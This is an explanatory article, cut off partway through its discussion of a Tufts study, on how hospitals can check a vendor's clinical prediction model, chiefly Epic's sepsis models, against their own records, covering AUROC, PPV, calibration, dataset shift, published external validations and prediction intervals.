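# Checking a clinical prediction model on a new hospital's records, and why the vendor's performance figure may not hold

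## Hospital prediction models and what it means to validate them

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that turns a patient's recorded data into a risk score for a specific outcome, such as sepsis, deterioration on the ward or readmission after discharge. Many of these models run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software a hospital uses to store and display patient data. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimates from a 2025 national survey that 70% of US hospitals use AI to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness. Of the hospitals with any predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR vendor.

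A hospital that adopts such a model usually receives the vendor's declared performance figure, which was measured on other hospitals' patients. Models have performed as declared at some hospitals and worse at others, so a hospital has good reason to test the model on its own records before its clinicians see the scores.

### From vital signs to an alert

Sepsis is organ failure caused by infection. It is a leading cause of death among US inpatients, and early treatment saves lives, so hospitals screen for it. Epic Systems, the market leader in US hospital record systems, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2 and more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic's own figures, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*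 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

The model uses data from routine care, such as temperature, blood pressure, white cell counts and orders for blood cultures. Every 15 minutes, the software takes each patient's current values and the model computes a new score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of version 2 at three hospitals in the Boston area. It describes a model with 66 features, or separate inputs, which Epic derived from 900 candidate variables. The model is a large set of small decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a few yes-or-no questions about their data. Each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Together, the trees produce a score from 0 to 100. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of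 30 does not mean that 30 in 100 such patients will develop sepsis.

Some inputs to such models describe the patient's condition, while others record what staff have done. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes another hospital's sepsis model, whose inputs included vital signs, laboratory results and existing illnesses. The inputs also included whether staff had given a drug, such as an antibiotic, or taken a measurement, such as blood lactate, in a given hour. These records of staff activity improved the model's performance, but they also make the score depend on the hospital's habits, since two equally ill patients can score differently if one hospital orders lactate tests earlier than the other.

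A score has no effect on care until somebody chooses a threshold, the score at which the software raises an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied emergency departments where the threshold for version 1 was 6. The alert was a pop-up that interrupted doctors and nurses only when they opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached the threshold. For version 2, according to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation and leaves the final choice to the hospital. A hospital can also run the model in silent mode, on live data with the scores hidden from clinicians, as the Boston hospitals were doing at the time.

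The right threshold differs between hospitals. Wong and colleagues worked out the score at which each of four US health systems would catch 60% of its sepsis cases, and got 14, 29, 35 and 37. All four had fine-tuned the model on their own past records, so they were not running quite the same model.

### A vendor's sheet, worked through

Suppose a vendor offers a hospital a sepsis model with the sheet below. The vendor is fictitious, but the numbers are realistic for a sepsis model.

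| Measure | Declared figure |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity | 80% |
| Specificity | 85% |
| Patients with the outcome | 7% |

These figures are easiest to read when applied to 1,000 patients, each counted once. At an outcome rate of 7%, 70 of them develop sepsis and 930 do not.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags. At a sensitivity of 80 per cent, the model flags 56 of the 70 patients with sepsis and misses 14. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag. At a specificity of 85 per cent, the model does not flag about 790 of the 930 patients who do not develop sepsis, but the other 140 or so set off an alert.

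| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 56 | 140 | 196 |
| No alert | 14 | 790 | 804 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

A nurse who answers these alerts will mostly want to know how many of them are right. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who prove to have the outcome: 56 out of 196, or about 29%. For every true alert there are two and a half false ones. The sheet has no line for PPV, but a buyer can always derive it from the other three figures:

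PPV = (sensitivity × outcome rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × outcome rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − outcome rate)]

With the vendor's numbers, PPV is 0.056 ÷ (0.056 + 0.1395), or 0.286. The formula includes the outcome rate, so PPV is lower at a hospital with less sepsis even if sensitivity and specificity match the vendor's figures.

The same table gives the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the outcome. It is 790 out of 804, or 98%, which is only about 5 percentage points higher than the 93% of all patients who stayed free of sepsis.

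The measured results for Epic's version 2 are somewhat worse than those on the invented sheet. Wong and colleagues found specificities between 83% and 96% and PPVs between 13% and 26% at the thresholds that caught 60% of cases. Tuttle and colleagues counted about six false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 25 in the Boston hospitals, where 3.3% of stays involved sepsis.

Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold the hospital chooses. Lowering it catches more of the 70 patients who develop sepsis but wrongly flags more of the 930 who do not, and raising it does the reverse. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alert rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than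 a randomly chosen patient without it. The 1,000 patients form 70 × 930 = 65,100 pairs of one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not. An AUROC of 0.83 means that the sepsis patient has the higher score in about 54,000 of those pairs. A model that scored patients at random would rank about half the pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would rank them all correctly, for an AUROC of 1.

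Statisticians call this ability to rank patients discrimination. A model needs it, but buyers easily overestimate what it shows. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) compare 32 performance measures in a guidance paper, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They recommend reporting the AUROC but hold that no value of it makes a model "useful". Usefulness depends on how much harm missed cases and false alarms do, which the AUROC doesn't measure. Van Calster and colleagues want clinicians to set the threshold on medical grounds, by deciding how many false positives they would accept for one true positive. Their example is a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needed, and a threshold of 5% means accepting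 up to 19. For a sepsis alert, the acceptable number depends on what the alert triggers. Two and a half false alerts for each true one may be acceptable if a nurse takes a second look at the patient, but much less so if the alert leads straight to antibiotics.

The vendor's sheet omits several details that can change the performance figure even if the model stays the same. One is whether the vendor scored the model once per patient or once per prediction. A model that runs every 15 minutes makes nearly 400 predictions for a patient who stays four days. The sheet also omits the outcome definition, which is the rule for deciding from the records which patients count as having had sepsis and when. It does not describe the patients or identify the record system that supplied the data.

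### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the proportion of patients who have the outcome. If a model assigns a 10% risk of sepsis to each of 100 patients and about 10 of them develop it, the model is well calibrated at that level of risk. If only 4 do, the model overstates the risk by a factor of 2.5, and a clinician who treats every patient with a predicted risk of 10% or more will treat many who did not need it.

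The AUROC cannot reveal this fault, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with their tumour model. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but would put even a woman who almost certainly has cancer below the threshold for the larger operation. A high AUROC therefore does not show that the predicted risk for an individual patient is accurate, and *Risk prediction for individual patients* urges clinicians who want to tell a patient her risk to insist on excellent calibration.

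The vendor's sheet gives no calibration figure. This is a serious gap because calibration usually suffers more than discrimination when a model moves to a new place or ages, according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023). A score like Epic's is not a probability, so a hospital first has to find out what proportion of its own patients at each score go on to develop sepsis.

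### Internal, temporal, geographic and local validation

Validation means measuring how a finished model performs on a particular set of patients. A vendor that calls its model "validated" therefore tells the buyer very little unless it also says which patients the model was tested on and when.

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same population as the development data. In cross-validation, for example, the developer divides the records into five or ten parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. Bootstrapping serves a similar purpose using repeated random samples. Both methods guard against overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its development data that will not recur in other patients.

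External validation tests a model on patients from a different place or period than the development data. In *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms*, de Hond, Shah and colleagues (2023) separate the forms of external validation by the question each answers and who needs the answer. The table follows their scheme and adds a row for local validation.

| Type | Patients in the test | Question it answers |
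|---|---|---|
| Internal | Same population as the development data | Did the model learn a pattern that holds for other patients like these? |
| Temporal | Same hospital, later period | Does the model still work where its developers built it? |
| Geographic | Other hospitals | Does the model work elsewhere, and how much does its performance vary? |
| Local | The hospital that intends to use the model | Does the model work here, on our patients and our records? |

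de Hond and colleagues also list domain validation, which tests a model in a different clinical context, such as children instead of adults or surgical patients instead of emergency ones. A hospital needs it when it wants to use a model beyond the purpose for which the vendor built it.

Some of these tests are more demanding than others. A review of the guidance literature, *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, treats internal validation as the minimum for any model and temporal validation as a weak form of evidence. Geographic validation is stronger, and good results from many hospitals give a buyer grounds for confidence, but they don't establish how the model will perform at the buyer's own hospital. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that even when a model has done well at tens of sites with little variation between them, nobody can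 guarantee its performance at the next one, because patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. They call a single external validation "only a snapshot" and recommend a local validation before a hospital puts a model into use. By the same reasoning, a local validation is also a snapshot, and a good result this year doesn't guarantee good performance in later years.

### Dataset shift

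When a model performs differently at a new hospital, the usually suspected cause is dataset shift, which is any difference between the data the developers used to build the model and the data the hospital runs it on. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) describes three basic shifts in terms of X and Y, along with a common cause of them that lies in the measurements. X is everything the model receives about a patient, such as age, temperature and laboratory results, and Y is the outcome, here whether the patient develops sepsis.

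In **covariate shift**, the new hospital treats a different mix of patients, so P(X) changes. The clearest example is a model built on adults and used on children. A milder shift occurs when a city hospital acquires rural practices.

In **prior probability shift**, the outcome rate, P(Y), is higher or lower than it was in the development data. Wan and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, that was developed on patients already referred to specialist care. Its sensitivity and specificity were both lower in general practice, where fewer patients have a clot.

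**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of an outcome Y given a patient's record X. Patients with identical records then run different risks in different hospitals. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* gives the example of a hospital that intervenes early and aggressively, so that fewer patients deteriorate from the same starting condition. An epidemic can have a similar effect. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alert in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Because of Covid-19, fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before.

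**The same fact can be recorded differently.** A laboratory may adopt a new assay, or the software may store a measurement in another form, so the numbers in the record can change even if the patients and their illnesses do not. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other conditions, so "troponin positive" in the record no longer means the same thing. Wan and colleagues call this domain shift and treat it as a cause of the three basic shifts because it can show up as any of them.

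Several shifts often occur together, and one can cause another. Suppose that at every hospital, patients under 65 have a 2% risk of sepsis and older patients have a 12% risk. Where the two groups are equal in size, the overall rate is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 12% = 7%, as on the vendor's sheet. Where four in five patients are under 65, it is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%. The relation between age and sepsis is the same at both hospitals, but the different mix of ages changes the overall rate. An analyst who saw only the two rates could not tell the second hospital from one with the same mix of ages as the first and better infection control. The remedies would also differ, because a wrong outcome rate may need only an adjustment to the predicted risks, while a changed relation between X and Y may mean retraining the model.

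Some of the gap between two results may be due to chance rather than dataset shift, because two samples from the same population give slightly different AUROCs. Wan and colleagues distinguish this sampling error from dataset shift.

### The domain expert

Data alone will not always show which shift a hospital faces. Wan and colleagues observe that a difference in the underlying biology may leave no detectable mark in the records, in which case finding it takes clinical knowledge. A domain expert can provide that knowledge. This is a clinician, or a clinical informatician (a specialist in how clinical staff use the record system), who knows how this hospital treats its patients and records their care. A data scientist can compute every measure described above from an extract of the records, and the vendor knows how its engineers built the model, but neither is likely to know why, for example,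 the number of lactate tests doubled one spring.

Doctors often order lab tests through an order set, a bundle they can request with one click. If a hospital adds lactate to its standard admission bundle, a lactate order no longer suggests that a doctor was worried about the patient. A model that learned to treat the order as a warning sign will then overstate the risk of every patient who gets the bundle. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* cites research finding that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did.

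Insiders also understand how billing affects the records. The same supplement describes what happened when Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups. Recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among those patients fell. Someone who worked in the hospital at the time would remember the new codes, but a reader with only a table of yearly totals could mistake the change for an epidemic of milder sepsis.

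Local knowledge can also help a hospital judge the effect of a vendor's instruction. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2 scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count, a routine blood test, is available. Wong and colleagues followed that advice and had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because those patients met the sepsis criteria before they had a usable score. An emergency nurse could estimate roughly where her own department falls in that range because she knows how long the laboratory takes overnight.

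The domain expert may in turn lack statistical training. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* lists interpreting validation results and checking a vendor's claims against published evidence among the essential skills of a clinician who uses AI. It adds that employers and educators seldom require or test these skills. A hospital without someone trained in both medicine and statistics will need a clinician and an analyst to go through the records together.

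## How vendors' figures have held up at other hospitals

### Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model on about 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. It reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and other University of Michigan researchers published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63.

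Epic's range is 0.26 to 0.33 above the chance level of 0.5. At Michigan, the model scored 0.13 above chance, at most half as much.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). The table shows these counts per 1,000 hospitalisations, beside the fictitious vendor's sheet from the previous section.

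| Per 1,000 patients or hospitalisations | Fictitious sheet | Epic version 1 at Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 70 | 66 |
| Cases flagged | 56 | 22 |
| Cases missed | 14 | 44 |
| False alerts | 140 | 159 |
| PPV | 29% | 12% |

The workload is nearly the same in both columns, at 196 and 181 alerts, but the Michigan alerts catch fewer than half as many cases. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), Singh says staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

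Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before it switches the model on. The threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on it. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model would have missed at least as many cases.

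Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients whom clinicians would otherwise overlook, and that it would probably have identified 183 of them at Michigan. These were patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Finding them could have been beneficial, but the hospital would have had to look into about 38 flagged hospitalisations for each one.

Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. He told University of Michigan IHPI that the two sides defined sepsis and its time of onset differently, so the gap between 0.63 and the declared range is partly due to those definitions.

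### Twenty-two studies of Epic's tools

Michigan might have been an unusual hospital. For *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) searched for external validations from January 2018 to August 2025. They found 22 studies covering 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. For each tool with at least two studies, they calculated a pooled AUROC, an average that accounts for the precision of each result and the differences between sites.

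The table gives their results. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an average is. The last column shows the lowest and highest AUROC in any single group of patients.

| Epic tool | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC elsewhere | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis model, version 1 | 0.76–0.83, no average given | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.54–0.72 |
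| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 (0.73–0.74) | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | 0.89 (0.89–0.90) | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77, no interval given | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, performed almost exactly as Epic had reported. A model that predicts death in intensive care did too, though only one study had tested it. In that study, the Mayo Clinic measured an AUROC of 0.89, compared with Epic's 0.90.

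Patel and colleagues conclude that the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life tools fell short of Epic's figures. The evidence is strongest for sepsis, where none of the eleven results reached 0.76, the bottom of Epic's range. Nine of them came from one hospital network, where the same model's results ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at the hospitals with more sepsis and sicker patients.

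For readmission, the pooled AUROC is slightly below Epic's figure of 0.73, possibly because of which patients were included. The pooled figure covers a Swiss hospital, a group of cancer patients, and a group receiving antibiotics by drip or injection outside hospital, for whom the model was no better than chance. In the four tests on general inpatients at US hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and Epic's figure is in the middle of that range.

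The end-of-life index shows a larger gap, though two of its three studies included only cancer patients. People with the same serious disease resemble one another more than the general population does, which makes them harder to rank by risk. The third study followed 215,731 people aged 65 or older and still found only 0.82, compared with Epic's 0.89. There is less evidence on missed appointments, with only two studies, one of them limited to people with HIV.

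The results behind these averages varied widely between hospitals. Patel and colleagues estimated that, for each of the five tools, at least 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance (a statistic called I²). They also warn that hospitals with disappointing results may be less likely to publish them, in which case the true averages would be even lower.

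*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, published by TechTarget, includes Epic's reply. A spokesperson said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, that hospitals can now adapt some of the current ones to their own data, and that Epic already advises its customers to validate locally. This is a fair point about the sepsis model, because a newer version has done better. But it does not make the original figure for version 1 accurate, and many health care organisations were still using that version in 2025.

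### Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems

Epic cited the study by Wong and colleagues as evidence for the newer model. The study covered 227,091 encounters between August 2023 and March 2025 at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, six Emory Healthcare hospitals in Georgia, and MetroHealth, a Cleveland hospital that serves many poorer patients. All four systems had been using version 1 for their sepsis alerts. When they switched to version 2, they left version 1 running in the background, so both models scored the same patients under the same definition of sepsis.

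Epic's staff had told the researchers that version 2 achieved AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites in the company's own validation. Counting each encounter once, Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 in Oregon, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth, so only Michigan was slightly below Epic's range. Tuttle and colleagues, who counted each hospitalisation once, measured 0.86 at the Boston hospitals.

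Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 at the same four systems, and version 2 beat it at every one. Version 1's best result was slightly above Epic's stated range, and no site in the meta-analysis had reached that range. A hospital could have found version 1 as good as advertised or close to useless, depending on where it was and how it defined sepsis.

All four systems had fine-tuned version 2 before testing it, so the results show how the model performs after tuning. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how it performs without tuning. For the same reason, nobody can tell how much of the improvement over version 1 came from the new model and how much from the tuning. According to Patel and colleagues, Epic recommends tuning on at least 35,000 encounters, which a small hospital may take years to accumulate.

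Clinicians also saw the alerts during the test. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis counts those orders as evidence of a suspected infection. Some alerts may have helped produce the diagnosis they appeared to predict, which would inflate the AUROC. Wong and colleagues think the effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch and staff at all four systems were already used to alerts from version 1.

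### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

A model can also perform well at a new hospital without local tuning. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch on its own records from 2014 and 2015 and has used it since November 2018. This is the model described earlier whose inputs include whether staff have given a drug or taken a measurement. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on the records of 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The visits took place in 2020 and 2021, the first two years of Covid-19, in a different state and a different kind of hospital from Duke.

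The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four Summa departments. The study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives an AUROC of 0.882 from internal validation and 0.943 from a later period at Duke, and elsewhere cites 0.83 for the original model. Three of the four Summa results are slightly below 0.943, and all four are above the other two figures. Whichever Duke figure is used, the AUROC fell little or not at all at Summa.

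The test's design may have helped the model. The researchers applied Duke's definition of sepsis at Summa, so differences in definition did not affect the comparison. They also looked only at the first 36 hours after arrival at the emergency department. Sepsis that begins before admission is probably easier to predict than sepsis that develops on the ward, as Wong and colleagues suggest in explaining their own results. The model's developers also took part in the test, and fourteen of the fifteen authors work at Duke or at Cohere Med, a company in California. These points don't show that the result is wrong, but a test by people with no stake in the model would be stronger evidence.

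The Summa results also show that the site with the highest AUROC need not have the highest share of correct alerts. The highest AUROC, 0.960, came from a standalone emergency department where only about 1% of visits involved sepsis. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases there, 16% of alerts were correct. The main hospital's emergency department had a lower AUROC, 0.919, but nearly 4% of its visits involved sepsis, and 24% of alerts were correct at the same sensitivity.

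Valan and colleagues used only past records, and results may differ in live use. STAT News' *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) quotes Weissman, a University of Pennsylvania researcher, who warns that the data sources are "totally different when they're moved to real time". Summa's engineers would have to build new connections to supply the model with live data, and its clinical leaders would have to decide who receives an alert and what that person does next.

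### The wider record in intensive care

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care patients from routine records. More than half of the studies predicted death, and others predicted complications such as sepsis or kidney injury. Only 84 studies (14.7%) tested the model at a hospital that had supplied none of its development data.

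For models that had been tested at a new hospital, Rockenschaub and colleagues compared the AUROC there with the one from internal validation. It fell by 0.037 on average. The loss was greater than 0.05 in about half the studies, and in 5.5% of them the AUROC rose by more than 0.05. The changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The AUROC of version 1 of Epic's sepsis model fell by at least 0.13 at Michigan, which is well above the average loss but far below the largest.

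Subtracting 0.037 from a vendor's figure does not give a reliable estimate for a new hospital, because the 0.037 comes from research models, few of which were tested across a wide range of hospitals. Of the 84 studies, 70 used one or both of two public US databases, MIMIC and eICU, and 36 used no other data. Testing a model from one of these well-prepared databases on the other does not show how it would perform on an ordinary hospital's live record system. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a more recent review, also found that performance in external tests was moderate and highly variable, and that studies relied heavily on a few datasets.

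The average loss can be much larger in other fields. Van Calster and colleagues cite an external validation of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the development data to 0.64 in the new data. Part of the fall occurred because the new data came from clinical trials, which tend to enrol patients who are more alike than those in ordinary care.

### The argument that no model is ever validated

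Results this uneven make it unclear what a hospital can conclude when a model has passed a test elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the hospital should never conclude that the model is "validated", as if that were a lasting property.

1. Patients differ from one hospital to another, even when the hospitals are of the same type and apply the same criteria for including patients.
2. Hospitals differ in how they measure and record both the model's inputs and the outcome.
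3. Patients, treatments and measurements all change over time.
4. A model's performance depends on the patients and on the measurements, so it will vary between places and over time.
5. A validation study measures performance only in particular places over a particular period.
6. Therefore no validation study, however good its result, can establish that the model will work everywhere or that it will go on working.

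The first three premises are claims of fact, and Van Calster and colleagues support each with examples. For the first, they describe a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries. In specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere, and all the models tested ranked patients better in the specialist centres.

One model detected hip fractures in X-ray images with an AUROC of 0.78 on new images from the same hospitals. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture patients who matched on age, sex and other personal characteristics, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the images on details such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent accuracy had come from how the hospitals handled their patients, and another hospital might handle them differently.

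The example given for the third premise is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted a death rate of 5.6% and the actual rate was 4.1%. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%. Its AUROC did not decline steadily over those years, so a hospital that tracked only that figure would have missed the growing gap between predicted and actual deaths.

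If a model has been tested on recent data from dozens of hospitals of many kinds, and it ranked patients well and predicted their risks accurately at nearly all of them, refusing to call it validated seems pedantic. Doctors rely on drugs and blood tests that have never been tried in their own hospital, without expecting a guarantee.

Van Calster and colleagues consider this case and answer that such a record is reassuring but cannot guarantee the result at the next hospital. They are right, but a hospital usually needs to know only how likely the model is to work well enough, and a consistent record at dozens of varied hospitals is strong evidence on that question. Their argument is stronger for most models, which have had only one or a few external tests, with results that vary widely. It is also a reason not to take common shortcuts, such as declaring a model validated because its AUROC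 exceeded 0.7 or 0.8 in a single new dataset.

### What to expect at the next hospital

The degree of consistency between hospitals can be put into numbers. Suppose that each hospital has its own true AUROC for a given model, and that these values are scattered around an average with a standard deviation τ (tau). Researchers who pool the results of several hospitals can estimate the average, with some uncertainty, the standard error (SE). They can then calculate two different intervals:

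95% confidence interval = average ± 2 × SE

95% prediction interval = average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

The confidence interval shows how precisely the researchers know the average. The prediction interval shows where the result at one more hospital is likely to fall, if that hospital resembles those already tested. As more hospitals test the model, SE shrinks towards zero and the confidence interval becomes very narrow. But the prediction interval stays wide if τ is large, because more testing does not remove real differences between hospitals. The multiplier of 2 is approximate and should be larger when only a few hospitals have been tested.

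Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts death among hospital patients with Covid-19. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval ran from 0.63 to 0.87. At the next hospital, the model could perform excellently or about as poorly as Epic's first sepsis model did at Michigan.

The predicted risks were even less dependable. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths that the model predicted, so it overstated the risk. The prediction interval ran from 23 to 189 deaths for every 100 predicted, which means the model would overstate the risk more than fourfold at some hospitals and understate it by nearly half at others. Scaling every prediction down by about a third would correct the average, but it would make the predictions worse at hospitals where the model already understates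 the risk.

The same method gives a rough prediction interval for version 1 of Epic's sepsis model. The eleven AUROCs that Patel and colleagues list average 0.65, with a standard deviation of about 0.063. The samples are so large that nearly all of this spread reflects real differences, so 0.063 can serve as the estimate of τ. The standard error is 0.063 ÷ √11, or 0.019, and with eleven results the multiplier is about 2.2. The prediction interval is 0.65 ± 2.2 × √(0.063² + 0.019²), or roughly 0.50 to 0.79.

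The published confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, makes the model look consistently mediocre. The prediction interval is more useful to a buyer because it shows how the model might perform at the next hospital, where it might be worthless or might just reach the range that Epic declared. Even the prediction interval is probably too narrow, since nine of the eleven results came from one hospital network and the other two from Michigan. In the later study by Wong and colleagues, one of the four systems measured 0.84 for version 1, which is outside the prediction interval.

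A vendor's own interval can mislead a buyer in the same way. Epic's figure for its readmission model, 0.73 with an interval of 0.73 to 0.74, came from a single site. The interval is narrow because that site had many patients, but one site gives no information about τ, how much performance varies between hospitals. Several of Epic's other figures come from three sites, which is hardly better, because the multiplier rises above 4 and the prediction interval is usually too wide to be useful. A buyer therefore learns more from the AUROC at each hospital that has tested the model than from a pooled figure with a narrow interval.

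## Counting patients or counting alerts

Two AUROCs are comparable only if both are based on the same unit, such as the hospital stay or the individual prediction. Tuttle and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model at the three Boston-area hospitals and measured an AUROC of 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The model, the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same in both calculations.

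### One patient, counted both ways

In an encounter-level evaluation, the analyst gives each hospital visit a single score, usually the highest one before the outcome. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that an alert fires the first time a patient's score crosses the threshold, so the highest score shows whether staff would have received any alert.

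In a prediction-level evaluation, every score counts separately. An alert is correct if the outcome follows within a fixed time, called the prediction horizon, and false if it does not.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis 20 hours after she arrives at a hospital where the threshold is 25. The table gives her score every two hours and judges each one using an eight-hour horizon. (Epic's model would produce eight times as many scores.)

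| Hours after arrival | Score | Sepsis within 8 hours? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | No | False alert |
| 4 | 28 | No | False alert |
| 6 | 14 | No | Correctly no alert |
| 8 | 10 | No | Correctly no alert |
| 10 | 12 | No | Correctly no alert |
| 12 | 18 | Yes | Missed |
| 14 | 22 | Yes | Missed |
| 16 | 27 | Yes | True alert |
| 18 | 41 | Yes | True alert |

At the encounter level, her highest score is 41, so she counts as one sepsis case that the model caught. At the prediction level, the model raised an alert at two of the four times when sepsis was no more than eight hours away, for a sensitivity of 50%. Two of its four alerts were true, so the PPV is also 50%.

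A different horizon changes these figures again. With a four-hour horizon, only the scores at 16 and 18 hours need to be high, so sensitivity rises to 100% while PPV stays at 50%. If the horizon is the rest of the stay, the two early alerts count as true and PPV rises to 100%, but five of the nine predictions are misses, so sensitivity is 44%. The right horizon depends on what the alert is for. A doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics needs to know about the next few hours, but a warning about the whole stay may be enough for a nurse keeping a list of patients to watch.

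### The Tufts study

The three Boston-area hospitals belong to the Tufts Medicine network. Tuttle and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospitalisations there between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. They tested the model as Epic supplies it, without localisation (tuning on the hospital's own records).

The encounter-level figure used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the entire stay. At a threshold of 25, the model flagged 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases (62%) and about 3,830 hospitalisations without sepsis, for a PPV of 14.5%. The median warning time for the sepsis cases it flagged was two hours.

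For the prediction-level figure, they started two hours after admission and repeated the same check every hour. They took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and looked at whether sepsis began in the next eight. This gave them a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, which they combined into a weighted average:

average AUROC = (n₂ × AUROC₂ + n₃ × AUROC₃ + …) ÷ (n₂ + n₃ + …)

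n₂ is the number of patients assessable at hour 2, and so on. The average was 0.62, and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six at the encounter level.

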